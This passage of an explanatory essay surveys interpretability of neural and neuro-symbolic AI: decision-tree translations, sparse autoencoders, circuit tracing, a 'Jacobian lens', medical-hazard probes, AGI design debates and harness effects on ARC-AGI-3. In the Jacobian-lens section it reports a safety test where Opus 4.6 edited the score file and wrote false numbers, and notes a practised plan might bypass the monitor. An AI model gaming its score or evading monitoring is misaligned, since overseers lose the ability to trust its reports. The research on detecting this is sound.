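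For larger controllers, the trees mainly helped automated verification. Chang and colleagues used a solver to prove that a controller would reach its goal from every starting point in a given range. The proofs ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for the car's two-input controller, and up to twice as fast for the four-input controller of a cart that balances a pole. Since the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, a proof about the tree also holds for the network, and an engineer could rely on it without reading the tree.

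Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the translation to networks for images and sequences. They consider the complete tree intractable in practice, so their method builds only the branches that the training examples use. Each training image ends up at one leaf, so 60,000 images produce at most 60,000 leaves. If a new image switches the units on and off in a pattern that never occurred in training, the tree has no branch for it until someone adds one. Monke and colleagues warn that even the smaller trees may be too complex to understand, and that the method may still be impractical for large networks and image tasks.

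They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input matters to the output. In the network with two units, one more unit of $x$ adds 1 to the output when $x$ is between 1 and 3, and subtracts 1 when $x$ is above 3. These figures are exact because they come from the network's weights. Monke and colleagues compared their results with those of popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of inputs from outside the network. The estimates differed from the exact results, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Where they knew the correct answer in advance, only the exact method gave it. But a list of important inputs contains much less information than the tree. A doctor could learn from the list that a patient's age counted heavily in a diagnosis, but not how the network used the patient's age.

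## How far the neural part itself can now be explained

Some methods describe a network more briefly than an exact translation into a decision tree would, but with some error. Marra and colleagues suggest using these methods on the neural part of a hybrid. If the methods worked well enough, the opacity left in a hybrid would be temporary.

### More features than dimensions

Trying to explain a network by finding out what each unit responds to often fails, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a pedestrian, and a layer has one dimension per unit.

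Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| red light | 1 | 0 |
| pedestrian | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If there is only a pedestrian, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). To read a feature, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and add the products. This gives 1 for the pedestrian and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative results to zero leaves only the pedestrian. With a pedestrian and a red light, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both features read about 0.5, which is weaker but still clear. With all three, the directions cancel out and every feature reads zero. So superposition works only if few features are active at once. The first unit alone doesn't correspond to any one concept, because it rises for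 red lights and falls for pedestrians and wet roads.

Large networks gain far more from this than a third feature. Yang notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every direction had to carry one meaning, the number of concepts would grow only in proportion to the dimensions. He concludes that a language model readable throughout would lose too much capacity, so designers should ask for readable checkpoints and leave the computation between them opaque. This is a good argument against building such a model, but it doesn't rule out unpacking an ordinary model's activations into a longer list afterwards.

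A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, does this. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations, which amount to

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + \text{error}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f$ is a much longer list of feature strengths. The autoencoder learns the weights $W$ and constants $b$, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the strengths at zero. With the three directions above as its dictionary, the autoencoder could represent the activation (−0.4, 0.9) as "pedestrian" with strength 1. This gives a reconstruction of (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0.03).

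The features come without names, so people or language models name them by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. They can get a name wrong, as they can when naming a variable in a learned program.

The usual scores can greatly understate the error term. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, that explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the dictionaries reproduce almost perfectly. They leave 33% of the variance unexplained in the remaining directions, which the paper calls content. Across the models tested, dictionaries that could use 64 features at a time left 12 to 33% of the content variance unexplained. A modified design reduced this error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

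### Tracing a single output

A dictionary lists the features present at one place in a network, but doesn't show how they led to the output. Circuit tracing tries to connect these features. In a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, process it at each token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what the MLP does to its input. A person can then follow the computation through the transcoders' features.

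The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add a correction to each block, equal to the difference between its real output and the transcoder's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original only on the input used to compute the corrections, because another input would need different ones. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values on that input. The remaining computation is only multiplication and addition, so the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times a weight.

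A model given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should continue with "8". In an invented example, a "spider" feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the score for "8", a "legs" feature adds 0.5, and one of the corrections adds 0.3. The graph then shows readable sources for 1.7 of the total 2.0, or 85%, but nobody can tell what the 15% from the correction stands for.

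*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this in two ways on 100 prompts. The completeness score is the share of influence arriving at a typical point in the graph that comes from readable sources. The best design reached 90.2%. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through a correction. The best design reached only 61.7% on this score, compared with 57.7% for a simpler one. The second score is lower because unreadable influence accumulates from step to step. If 10% of the influence is unreadable at each step, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence through a five-step chain is readable from end to end.

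Even a complete graph doesn't explain the attention patterns. It could show that "webs" led to "spider", but not why the model attended to "webs". It would also cover only one output, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps up to 7,500 features per graph before pruning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods that go further and turn a network's internal representations into logical rules. These methods rely on special algorithms to keep the result from growing into thousands of unreadable commands, the same problem decision trees have.

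A graph also has to predict what happens in the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, warns that a graph can be consistent with itself and still get this wrong. It tests for this by switching off a feature in the original network and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. The two matched about as well as in earlier work on a language model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuits to detect unfaithful written reasoning, but calls them an approximation of the model's computation. A mismatch between the graph and the written reasoning could therefore come from an error in the graph.

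### The words a model could say but doesn't

Some of a language model's internal states appear much easier to read than the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model says now or later:

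$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activation from which the model chooses its next token. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all the later positions in each. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to produce a word. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which a person can read as a ranked list of words.

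For the prompt about webs, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. "Spider" is therefore a checkpoint in this case. They repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

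The lens also recovers some unwritten arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the top item on the list was first 21, then 42 in a later layer, and finally 49.

About 25 of these word vectors are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part has a special role, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word vectors and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant word vectors fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%.

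Gurnee and colleagues call this part a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which the brain makes a few items available to many processes at once. Much of what a model does doesn't use it. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while Sonnet read a Spanish passage. Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Removing the most active word vectors reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected simple classification. Anthropic wrote that Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates a decline on tasks such as analogies, translation and two-step questions.

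This amounts to something like symbols, but not a symbolic system. A vector for "France" can serve as the input to many operations, as a variable can in a program. Replacing it with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent. This was one of the better cases, since only 76 of 192 such swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words gave the intended answer, or 101 at double strength. The vectors also become rather like either–or choices. When the researchers fed in a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected its proportions, while layers from about a third of the way up settled on one country or the other.

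But a reader can't tell from a list of active words such as "dog", "man" and "bite" who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens doesn't show how concepts are bound together, or whether the model assigns them roles, as the tensor product for "lockable" does. The lens also has vectors only for concepts with single-token names, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Most importantly, the procedure that turns "spider" into "8" is still in the weights, so a person can read some of the values that the network passes along but not the rules it applies to them.

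Those values can still be very informative. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. As the model wrote the false numbers, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every bad plan, since a well-practised one might bypass the workspace. Their main results also come from a company studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

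### Reading an error without being able to correct it

An engineer who finds the right information inside a network may still be unable to make the network use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of these hazards (45%). The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activations whether a case is hazardous. Given one hazardous and one harmless case picked at random, the probe scores the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

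They describe the difference between these two figures as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. This overstates the gap. The first figure is the share of hazards found and the second measures how well the probe ranks pairs, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The software that scored Qwen's answers also missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With better scoring, Qwen recognised 73% of the hazards.

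The probe may also have had an easier task. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases a doctor wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. Given these counts, a probe that only distinguished the two kinds of text would rank about 83% of hazard-harmless pairs correctly, counting ties as half.

The attempts at correction don't depend on the size of the gap. The researchers tried to correct missed detections of hazards in both Qwen and Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. They strengthened or suppressed named concepts in Steerling and dictionary features in Qwen. They also pushed Qwen's activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones.

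| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, dictionary features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, one direction, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, one direction, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last one helped, and it left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. The result for dictionary features is weak evidence against dictionaries in general. Basu and colleagues trained their dictionary on only these 400 cases, and it was hardly sparse, using about 1,455 features per token. Random features had no effect either, which suggests the intervention was too weak to test anything.

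A difference in tasks may explain why these attempts failed when the swaps on Claude worked. Gurnee and colleagues knew which concept to remove and which to insert, and they counted a swap as successful if the answer changed accordingly. In a doctor's assistant, a change would need to correct wrong answers without affecting the rest. The method of choosing what to change may also matter. The Jacobian lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, whereas a probe selects them by how well they predict a label, so it can pick up information that the answer doesn't depend on. The lens appeared four months after Basu and colleagues' study and would be worth trying on the same cases.

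Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. A hybrid could easily include this as a rule requiring a doctor to review any case where the probe flags a hazard and the model doesn't. The rule would be readable, and fewer patients would suffer from the network's mistakes, though the network itself would remain uncorrected.

### Whether a hybrid makes its network easier to explain

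A network inside a hybrid may be easier to explain than one that does everything, because it has named outputs and may be smaller and have a narrower job. To test this directly, researchers could train similar networks with and without a symbolic part, then compare how much of each a dictionary or circuit could explain. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the evidence is indirect.

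Named outputs at least give a researcher a place to start. She could trace the probability that an image shows a 3 in the digit program, or "red light" in the car. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that Claude's workspace consists of words because words are all the model can produce, and they predict that models that generate images could develop a visual workspace. If they are right, a network whose only outputs are traffic concepts might organise its internal states around those concepts. Researchers could test this speculation by applying the same lens to such a network.

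Steerling suggests that naming a model's concepts isn't enough to explain it. Changing its hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and the best result with hazard concepts came from switching them off, which should have made hazards harder to detect. More than 99.9% of the concept values were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues think the model sends most of its information by other routes. Yang cites their study as evidence that a single checkpoint isn't sufficient, but the concept layer seems to have affected the output so little that it was hardly a checkpoint. In DeepProbLog, the rule receives only the concepts, so information can't reach it by other routes.

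Extremely small networks can be easier to explain. The controller with two inputs and one hidden unit turned out to be a single readable rule. Marra and colleagues hypothesize that explicit knowledge could leave a network with less to learn and so allow smaller models. Qwen has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the digit network. But having fewer units can also make features overlap more. The three features in the two-unit layer would be easy to read if the layer had a third unit. A smaller network is therefore easier to read only if its job requires correspondingly fewer features. The swaps worked least often on the smallest Claude model, but all the Claude models are large and general-purpose, so this is weak evidence about a network that reads digits.

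The neural part of a hybrid system may be hard to explain because of the task it performs. Recognising a pedestrian in the rain depends on many weak clues, and adding a symbolic rule for braking doesn't reduce their number. Researchers have had some success explaining narrow networks, for example by finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but they already knew which concepts to look for.

A network trained through rules can also organise its features in ways that the rules don't suggest, and *CPUNeSy* (2026) mentions reasoning shortcuts as a risk of such training. If the car's network is trained only on "stop" and "go", it may develop a single group of features for "reasons to stop", or divide those reasons differently, for example by whether they appear high or low in the image. A researcher who knew the car's rule would naturally look for two groups, one for pedestrians and one for red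 lights. An ordinary network trained to describe street scenes in words would be more likely to separate pedestrians from traffic lights, and might therefore be easier to interpret.

Circuit tracing could expose such a mistake. If an engineer traced "red light" back through the network and found features that respond to legs and coats, she would know the concept was wrong. She would have to name those features from the images that activate them, because the name "red light" would lead her to expect traffic lights.

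## Whether general intelligence needs an opaque part

A designer who can't explain a neural network might try to build a system without one. This is easy for narrow tasks such as calculating a payroll, but it is much less clear whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could work without one. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that can learn new concepts and act sensibly in roughly the range of situations that people can handle. Several writers have argued that any such system would need an opaque part.

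### Zero against seven billion

Loosemore contrasts two ways of building a mind. In "canonical logical AI", the basic elements stand for things in the world, and logical rules combine them into statements with some degree of truth. Each element must have a clear meaning, so the system can't spread the concept "dog" over a cluster of elements that mean nothing individually. The elements also can't have inner workings that make their combinations unpredictable. In "swarm relaxation", his term for reasoning by weak constraints, the elements may have no identifiable meaning, and each adjusts its state to fit many others.

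He then counts the systems of each kind that work at or near human level. He finds no logical ones and about seven billion that use swarm relaxation, roughly the human population in 2014.

Loosemore's conditions on logical systems apply only to the core. He allows a neural network at the edge, for instance to detect features in an image. The car with the braking rule would therefore count as a logical system, because its network only supplies the concepts and the decision follows from a rule. This means his argument covers some hybrids as well as the old symbolic programs. If he is right, a hybrid with a neural network for perception and a readable core is as unpromising as a system with no network, and the opaque part has to be in the core.

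The seven billion people in this count are closer to one example than to seven billion, because they all inherited the same basic brain from common ancestors. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the same essay, also acknowledges that nobody had yet built a swarm relaxation AGI, so in 2014 neither approach had a machine example. Language models have since provided better evidence. They may not meet Loosemore's standard for general intelligence, but they too rely on weak constraints, and they can do far more kinds of work than any logical system.

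*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay from 2023, adds evidence from other animals. Heavy heads would hinder flight, so intelligent flying species have smaller, more tightly packed neurons. Intelligence also came with bigger brains in animals only distantly related to us, so the pattern has several examples instead of one. However, one reader pointed out in a reply to the essay that evolution works under constraints that engineers don't share. Animals have legs because their moving parts have to stay connected to the body, but wheels often work better for an engineer crossing the same ground.

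Loosemore doesn't regard the opacity of swarm relaxation as a drawback. He was arguing against predictions that an AGI would pursue one goal to absurd lengths, for example by putting everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. He expects a system whose goals consist of many weak constraints to take more of the context into account and to have no single goal statement that could cause a disaster by being wrong. He may be right, but nobody could confirm it by reading the system, whereas an engineer who has to fix a badly worded goal can at least see it.

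### Difficulty that comes from the world

A neural network's weights are stored in huge tables of numbers called matrices. Some people who worry about AI call these matrices inscrutable and hope for an alternative. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that an alternative would probably be no easier to read. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a system that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 needs some understanding of the entire world, which would make it hard to read whatever its parts were.

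Networks built from matrices may even be the most readable kind. Anyone with a copy of the file can look up each weight and repeat the calculation exactly. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a connection can take a lot of work. One objection is that this comparison rests on intuition, since nobody knows how to program a working system like the brain, and the timing may turn out to be a detail that researchers can ignore.

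No notation can make a complete account of the world short, as the argument about text concludes, but the same content can be much harder to read in one form than in another. For example, DreamCoder's long and short programs for sorting a list do the same job. Similarly, if three features overlap in a layer with two units, a third unit would separate them without changing anything in the world. A commenter who agrees with the essay's main point also lists this kind of overlap, called superposition, among the reasons that networks are so hard to interpret. Some of the opacity therefore comes from how a network stores information, and nobody can tell how much would remain in the best possible form.

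The world's complexity may also make only part of a system unreadable. Another commenter suggests combining a readable policy, the part that chooses actions, with a world model that people can't read. In the car, for instance, the braking rule is one line long, however many weights the network needs to recognise a red light.

### An equivalent that may exist but be out of reach

One reply to the essay argues that it is contradictory to hope for interpretability while dismissing readable alternatives. Suppose researchers discover that a group of units in a network detects curves in images. They could replace those units with a curve detector written in ordinary code, and if they have understood the units correctly, the network will behave as before. They could repeat this until the whole network is readable code. So if people can fully interpret a network, a readable equivalent exists, and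 it makes sense to wish that someone had written it in the first place.

The essay answers that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. A decision tree can reproduce a ReLU network exactly, but methods that learn trees directly from data might not find the right one even in billions of years. Which programs can be found also depends on the search method, however. DreamCoder learned to write a sorting program that brute-force search would never have found.

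Another commenter expects direct design to be slower than training a network, but not astronomically slower, and gives chess as evidence. Hand-written formulas for judging positions worked reasonably well, and might have kept improving if networks hadn't replaced them. The claim is hard to test because the commenter expects such progress mainly in a world that had given up on networks. Chess is also a favourable case for direct design, because players had spent centuries naming the things that matter, such as king safety.

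The commenter who proposed replacing units with code adds that finding the network's algorithm can't require more computation than a training run, because training already finds it. Training finds it only as weights, though. Putting it into readable form is a separate task, and even the best tracing methods still leave a large share of the computation unexplained.

The commenter and the essay's author disagree most deeply about what intelligence involves. The commenter accepts that networks do better when designers know what a system should achieve but not how. The author replies that intelligence is largely the ability to deal with this situation, since an intelligent system has to adapt to things nobody prepared it for. This is a strong argument that a general system has to learn, but not that everything it learns has to be opaque, because systems can also learn programs and rules. So far,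 though, the most successful of these systems have relied on a network to suggest which programs to try.

### The price of full readability

Yang takes a middle position, with several readable checkpoints and an opaque network between them. He thinks a single checkpoint shows too little of a long computation for people to locate the cause of an error. In support, he cites Poggio's result that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs. The result doesn't show that these simpler functions correspond to anything people have a name for.

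He rejects full readability because it would mean giving up superposition. Connecting two layers of 4,096 units each takes about 17 million weights. If each of a million concepts had its own unit in both layers, connecting them would take a trillion weights, about 60,000 times as many. A designer could leave out most of those weights if most concepts didn't affect one another, but would have to find out which ones did. This makes full readability very hard to achieve, but it doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible without an opaque part. For anything as broad as today's language models, the difficulty may be enough to rule out full readability in practice.

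Checkpoints may be enough to stop a wrong refund. But a checkpoint with the wrong grounding would still meet Yang's requirements, and it would mislead an auditor who trusted its name.

Yang's paper contains no experiments, and he acknowledges that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's. He also says it is unclear which knowledge belongs in the network and which in the symbolic rules. A network suits questions of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, while rules suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula in a formal language is well formed. Yang is trying to build a broader vocabulary by merging the many existing symbolic systems.

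### Cyc as a test of hand-built breadth

The longest attempt to write such a vocabulary by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lenat wanted to state common sense explicitly. Typical entries are that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. From these, Cyc can infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. It now holds more than 25 million such entries, which its developers call axioms.

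Every step in the inference is readable, but the rules have exceptions. Some people don't love their children, and a mother who finds her daughter in a hospital bed probably won't smile, unless she wants to reassure her. Somebody has to write each exception by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who uses symbols wherever they help her robots, told the magazine that turning common sense into maths is "almost surely a bad idea".

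Cyc has contributed to AI projects and inspired others, including Google's Knowledge Graph, but after four decades it has not become a general-purpose system. Yang concludes that experts can't write a symbolic system with the breadth of a language model from scratch. That seems right, though Cyc is weaker evidence on whether a machine could learn an equally broad set of readable rules. Either set of rules would be hard to read in full. Reading Cyc at one axiom a minute without stopping would take about 48 years, although checking a single answer requires only the axioms behind it.

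A language model could perhaps write the axioms instead. For a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question into Cyc's language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation impressed the Cyc team at first, but one of its statements represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object.

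This is now weak evidence about what language models can do, since OpenAI's models translated long mathematical arguments into Lean in 2026. Lean accepted those translations, but they sometimes departed from the original arguments. Common sense would be harder to translate, because Lean at least rejects an invalid proof, but no program can reject the claim that parents always smile at their children, so someone would have to compare it with the world.

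### Marcus, Sutton and LeCun on adding symbols

Many researchers still expect symbols to be necessary. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no, and most thought that matching it would take a large contribution from symbolic AI.

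Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that systems built on human insights about a subject have repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computation for search and learning. He told the magazine that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies most directly to Cyc and hardly applies to rules that a machine learns for itself. Sutton also counts search, which is often an explicit procedure, among the methods that win. Stockfish fits his lesson well, since its developers dropped its hand-written formula and kept its search.

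Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called neuro-symbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The usual reason for this view is that training makes many small adjustments, while a symbol can only be true or false. DeepProbLog avoids this problem by working with probabilities, which can change gradually, so symbolic methods can be compatible with network training.

Marcus, who has campaigned for hybrid systems for years, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He was referring to notes Astra wrote for itself while playing unfamiliar games. He added that the key question is how robust this ability is, which nobody yet knows.

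Sutton could cite the same notes as evidence for his view. They show that symbols are useful, but a network learned to write the notes, and no engineer designed the notation or wrote the rules of the games into the model. The remaining disagreement between Marcus and Sutton is therefore whether people should supply the symbols, and Astra's notes don't support the view that they should.

Adding a symbolic program to a neural network clearly helps on some narrow tasks. Jiayuan Mao combines a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid reaches 92%.

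Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland thinks hybrid systems lack a "conductor" that could combine their neural and symbolic parts flexibly in any field. He would count a system with one as AGI. But if the conductor is a neural network, as it is when a language model chooses its own tools, the part that controls the system is opaque.

### Where current designs put the opacity

Designers can also divide a network instead of removing it. In a reply to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, Nathan Helm-Burger, who studied the brain for years, suggested keeping the large matrices but connecting them in fixed ways through narrow links. His model is the brain, where a region such as the substantia nigra has much the same location and function in different people and even different species. He doubts that people with electrodes in their brains could learn to hide their fear from a scientist by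 moving the activity to another region. According to another commenter, a function in an ordinary artificial network can appear anywhere, and somewhere else after retraining.

A narrow link limits how much an engineer has to understand. If it allows only a few possible messages, she can study when each one occurs, which she can't do for a link that carries 4,096 numbers. But like the concepts in a bottleneck model, the messages can have the wrong meanings or leave out something important.

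The essay favors this approach but suggests it will have limits, because smarter animals seem to have more general-purpose brain tissue, such as the cortex. Helm-Burger replied that the cortex is much less flexible than people think, since its neurons can change their connections only within a small area. Another comment pointed out that artificial networks also have fixed wiring but can still learn very different functions by changing the strengths of their connections. The anatomy of the cortex therefore doesn't settle how modular a general intelligence can be.

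LeCun's own proposal, which he set out in 2022, has separate modules for predicting the world and for judging outcomes. Its latent world model describes a situation as a vector and predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. The system then looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{choose } a_1, \dots, a_T \text{ to minimise } \sum_t C(s_t)$$

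Here $s_t$ is the vector for the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $f$ is the network that makes the prediction, and $C$ is the cost. If one term in $C$ is a penalty for coming within a metre of a person, anyone can read and change the objective. But $C$ receives only the vector, so something has to work out from thousands of unlabelled numbers whether a person is near. If another network does this, the explicit objective depends on that network's grounding, just as the braking rule depends on the grounding of "red light".

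In 2025, Meta researchers used a model of this type, V-JEPA 2, to make robot arms pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories. The objective was to minimize the difference between the vector for a picture of the desired result and the vector the model predicted. That objective is an explicit formula, but it is much harder to read than a rule about people and metres. No latent world model seems to have shown anything like a language model's range of abilities.

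OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is built around a shared symbolic graph that stores facts, rules and programs. Several methods, including logical inference, program search and neural networks, can work on this graph. People can read individual entries and inference steps. The neural networks are opaque, and as the graph grows, so are the interactions among the many numerical values that determine which entries receive attention. Hyperon's developers have released a programming language and prototypes, but don't seem to have demonstrated broad competence.

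The most radical of these proposals is *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*. It uses hypergraphs, diagrams in which one link can join more than two nodes. The "Prop-room" stores general concepts, such as what trees are like. The "Stage" models the current scene in only as much detail as the present goal requires, and one of its nodes stands for the agent's next action. The agent makes uncertain nodes more certain by checking which values fit the rest of the graph. For example, if the goal is to find food and the scene contains fruit, the most plausible next action may be to walk towards the fruit.

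This is a form of reasoning by constraints, like the bat network, but with labelled nodes. It therefore challenges Loosemore's division between systems with clear meanings and systems with the flexibility of many constraints. The bat network also shows the limits of labels, since the effect of one link depends on the others. The proposed agent would also have to create new concepts, which nobody would have named in advance, and define them by their connections to old ones. Neural networks would probably handle perception. The author has no working system and doesn't strongly expect the idea to succeed.

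| Design | What a person can read | Where the opacity sits | Breadth shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with tools | Notes, programs and tool calls | In the centre, where the model interprets the task and chooses tools | Office work, law, science, coding, unfamiliar games and some robot tasks |
| Latent world model | Some of the objectives | In the description and prediction of situations | Mainly video and handling objects with robot arms |
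| OpenCog Hyperon | Individual facts, rules and steps of inference | In neural components and the interaction of many entries | Prototypes |
| Prop-room and Stage | The current scene, goal and next action, if the labels are right | In perception and perhaps in learned concepts | None |

The broadest design therefore has an opaque centre. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November. The model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. OpenAI also claims that the model passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are the company's own figures, but no system with a readable core has comparable results of any kind. Part of the gap must come from money, since developers have spent far more on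 language models than on the alternatives. The comparison shows which design works best at present, but it is much weaker evidence of what would be possible with equal effort.

### How much comes from the surrounding software

A language model works inside a harness, the software that sends it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If the harness contributed most of a system's ability, the opaque part might matter less than it seems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows an unusually clear comparison because it reports the model's results with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

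The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model writes its own notes and can keep them throughout the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
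| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, although its weights were the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. The model matters too, since Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, 55 points less than Astra.

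Other models have also benefited from different software. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. Strands Agents, a supplier of agent software, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, but TNW reports a similar improvement with a harness from Nvidia.

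The Provider Adapter manages context by keeping and condensing text, which determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. A chess player who had to leave the room after every move, taking only a short note, would play better if she could stay at the board, but staying wouldn't teach her any rules or calculate any moves for her. The Adapter adds no rules of the games and no solver, so it isn't a symbolic reasoner, and the 99.9% is no evidence that symbolic software supplied the missing intelligence.

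The comparison may instead bear on whether making memory readable hurts performance. In the Standard harness, whatever Astra wants to remember has to go into notes that the testers can read. In the Adapter, it can also rely on reasoning they can't see, and it does much better. But the hidden reasoning may be mostly ordinary text that OpenAI keeps private, so the higher score isn't clear evidence that a readable memory is a handicap. A fairer test would preserve all of Astra's reasoning in readable form. If the score stayed near 99%, the 37-point gap would be due to Astra losing its earlier reasoning in the Standard harness, rather than to its memory being readable.

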